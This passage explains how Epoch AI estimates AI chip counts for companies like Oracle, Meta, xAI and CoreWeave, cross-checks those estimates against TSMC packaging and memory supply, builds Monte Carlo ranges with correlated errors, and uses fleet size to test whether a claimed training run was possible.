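Oracle publishes no GPU count, but the chips at its Abilene site provide a minimum. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle accounted for 7–8% of Nvidia's AI chip sales in 2025, or just over 500,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in the first three quarters. Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwells, or 250,000 H100e, in place by September. Oracle reportedly buys all the chips there, so about half of its estimated purchases went to Abilene. That share seems reasonable, since OpenAI is Oracle's largest cloud customer but not its only one.

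If Oracle had bought only the Abilene chips, its share would have been a little under 4%. Allowing three months between sale and installation raises this minimum to nearly 6%, assuming steady purchases and no stock left over from 2024. A much lower share is therefore hard to believe, but Abilene alone doesn't rule out a much higher one.

Epoch AI derived its estimate of 550,000 H100e for xAI from the Colossus sites, so comparing the estimate with those sites would not test its accuracy. The estimate leaves out a smaller data center in Atlanta with about 12,000 GPUs. The only separate check is the revenue-based estimate of roughly 700,000 H100e, which assumes that SpaceX is the unnamed customer in Nvidia's accounts.

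In January 2024, Meta planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips and bring its fleet to 600,000 H100 equivalents by the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates that it had 830,000 by then, 38% more. AMD chips could explain the difference. Meta had an estimated 170,000 to 250,000 MI300Xs. If its target didn't include them, and each counts as one H100 equivalent, the total would be 770,000 to 850,000.

That explanation fits, but it assumes Meta carried out its plan, which is unconfirmed and therefore much weaker evidence than CoreWeave's count. If Meta bought only the 224,000 Nvidia GPUs that Omdia estimated, it would have ended the year with 484,000 H100e, not counting AMD chips.

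### Could the factories have made that many chips?

Another check starts with the parts that go into each accelerator. TSMC makes the processors on silicon wafers and joins each processor to its high-bandwidth memory in a packaging process called CoWoS. Epoch AI takes its estimates of chips sold, allows for unsold stock, and calculates how many parts the factories would have needed about two months before each sale. For packaging:

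wafers needed = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × fraction that work)

For illustration, if a packaging wafer holds 15 GPUs and 95% of them work, a million GPUs need about 70,000 wafers. Industry reports suggest that TSMC could package about 645,000 wafers in 2025. Epoch AI compares the supply of each part with the amount needed for chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon:

| Part | Share of 2025 supply used | Possible increase in chips before supply runs out |
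|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 15% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 90% | 11% |
| Advanced processor wafers | 10% | tenfold |

Packaging and memory provide a useful upper limit on the total number of chips, if the assumed mix of chips is right. Processor wafers don't, because most go into phones and other products. The packaging limit is uncertain because reported capacity ranges from about 600,000 to 690,000 wafers, which would leave room for 7% to 23% more chips.

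The check is less useful as a lower limit because some capacity may have gone unused. But TSMC's chief executive said packaging was sold out through 2025, so a very large overcount is unlikely.

Outside analysts mostly agree with Epoch AI about Nvidia. JP Morgan estimates that Nvidia's chips used 192,000 packaging wafers in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates 187,000. The gap is larger for Google. JP Morgan assigns 70,000 wafers to Broadcom in 2024, while Epoch AI assigns 51,000 to Google's TPUs. JP Morgan's figure may include chips that Broadcom designed for other customers, such as Meta. If it doesn't, Epoch AI may have undercounted that year's TPUs by more than a quarter.

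A parts count also includes chips that no customer has bought. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia's unsold H20s provided a test of Epoch AI's cost estimates. When US export rules blocked H20 sales in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of the chips. Dividing that by Epoch AI's estimated production cost per chip gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matches the range in other reports.

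None of this helps estimate how many chips each buyer received. Even if the parts check confirmed Nvidia's total exactly, the estimate of Microsoft's share could still be wrong by a third.

### How analysts build a range

Epoch AI usually gives a median and a 90% range, which it calculates by Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst first sets a range for each uncertain input, such as the price of a chip. A computer then picks a random value from each range, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this thousands of times (10,000 for Epoch AI's estimates of chip parts). The 90% range excludes the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the results.

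Independent errors partly cancel. If the price could be wrong by a and the customer's share by b, the combined error is roughly:

combined error ≈ √(a² + b²)

If the errors are independent, a 10% error in price and a 15% error in share combine to about 18%, not 25%. Timing errors can also cancel. If a model puts some chips in June instead of July, two quarters are wrong but the annual total is right, which is one reason Epoch AI trusts its annual figures more than its quarterly ones. A price that is 10% too high all year still makes the annual total wrong.

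The simulation covers only the uncertainties the analyst includes. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave added 237,000 to 258,000 GPUs in 2025, a range of about 4% either way. This range allows for errors in Nvidia's sales mix, the deployment lag and the power needs of Blackwells, but Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave bought roughly the same mix as other buyers. If CoreWeave had installed only B300s, the true number would be 217,000, well below the range.

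### Errors that move together

Errors in the hyperscalers' estimated shares of Nvidia's revenue are linked, because the shares have to fit Nvidia's statement that large cloud providers made up about half of its data-center revenue for most of 2025. If Amazon and Google each accounted for 5% instead of the estimated 9%, other cloud providers would have to make up the missing eight points. If six of those points went to Microsoft, its share would rise from 21% to 27%, increasing its estimated chip purchases by 29%.

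A model that sampled each share independently would often produce impossible totals. For example, an analyst might think Microsoft's share could be as high as 25%, Amazon's and Google's 12% each, and Oracle's 10%. Each figure is plausible alone, but together they come to 59%.

Estimates for the five hyperscalers combined are more reliable than estimates for each company. Epoch AI finds that the five owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Mistakenly attributing some of Microsoft's GPUs to Amazon would change both companies' totals but not the 71%.

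An error in the price assumed for Nvidia's chips moves every buyer's count in the same direction. If the assumed price is 10% too high, the estimates for Microsoft and Meta are both about 9% too low, and their ranking doesn't change. Google's TPU count stays the same, so the error exaggerates Google's lead over Microsoft.

Two methods can also agree because they share an input, as Epoch AI's capex ratio and the analysts' customer shares do. The power-based count for CoreWeave uses Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales mix, and the parts check takes its chip numbers from the same model. If that model overstated Blackwell's share of sales, the CoreWeave estimate would be too low for GPUs and too high for computing power, and the parts check would start from the wrong chip numbers.

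Two results are not separate evidence if a single wrong number would make both wrong. The power and spending estimates for OpenAI largely avoid this problem.

### Testing a claimed training run

Even a wide range can be enough to test a claim about a training run. Suppose Meta had announced that its main AI division trained a model in the last 100 days of 2025, using 8-bit arithmetic throughout. The number of chips the run needed is:

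H100e needed = total operations ÷ (1.979 × 10^15 × fraction of peak speed × 86,400 × days)

Here 1.979 × 10^15 is the H100's peak number of operations per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Epoch AI estimates that the division had between 0.61 million and 1.64 million H100e at the end of the year. At 40% of peak speed, three possible claims compare as follows:

| Claimed size of run | H100e needed for 100 days | Result |
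|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^27 operations | 0.29 million | Possible even with the low estimate |
| 6 × 10^27 operations | 0.88 million | Possible only if the fleet is large enough |
| 5 × 10^28 operations | 7.3 million | Impossible even with the high estimate |

To reject a claim, an analyst should use assumptions that favor the company. Even at 60% of peak speed, finishing the largest run in 100 days would take 4.9 million H100e, more than twice the 2.31 million that Meta owned in total. Meta would have had to rent millions more, and its known rental deals were far too small. With 1.64 million H100e at 40% of peak speed, the run would have taken about 15 months.

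The smallest run needs fewer than half the chips in the low estimate, but that doesn't show that the run took place. The division may have used its chips to run finished models, or spread them over sites that couldn't work together on one job. Meta's accounts would look the same in either case.

The test doesn't help when a company denies having trained a large model. Even at the low estimate, Meta's division could have carried out about 4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days. To find out whether it did, an inspector would need records of what the chips were running.
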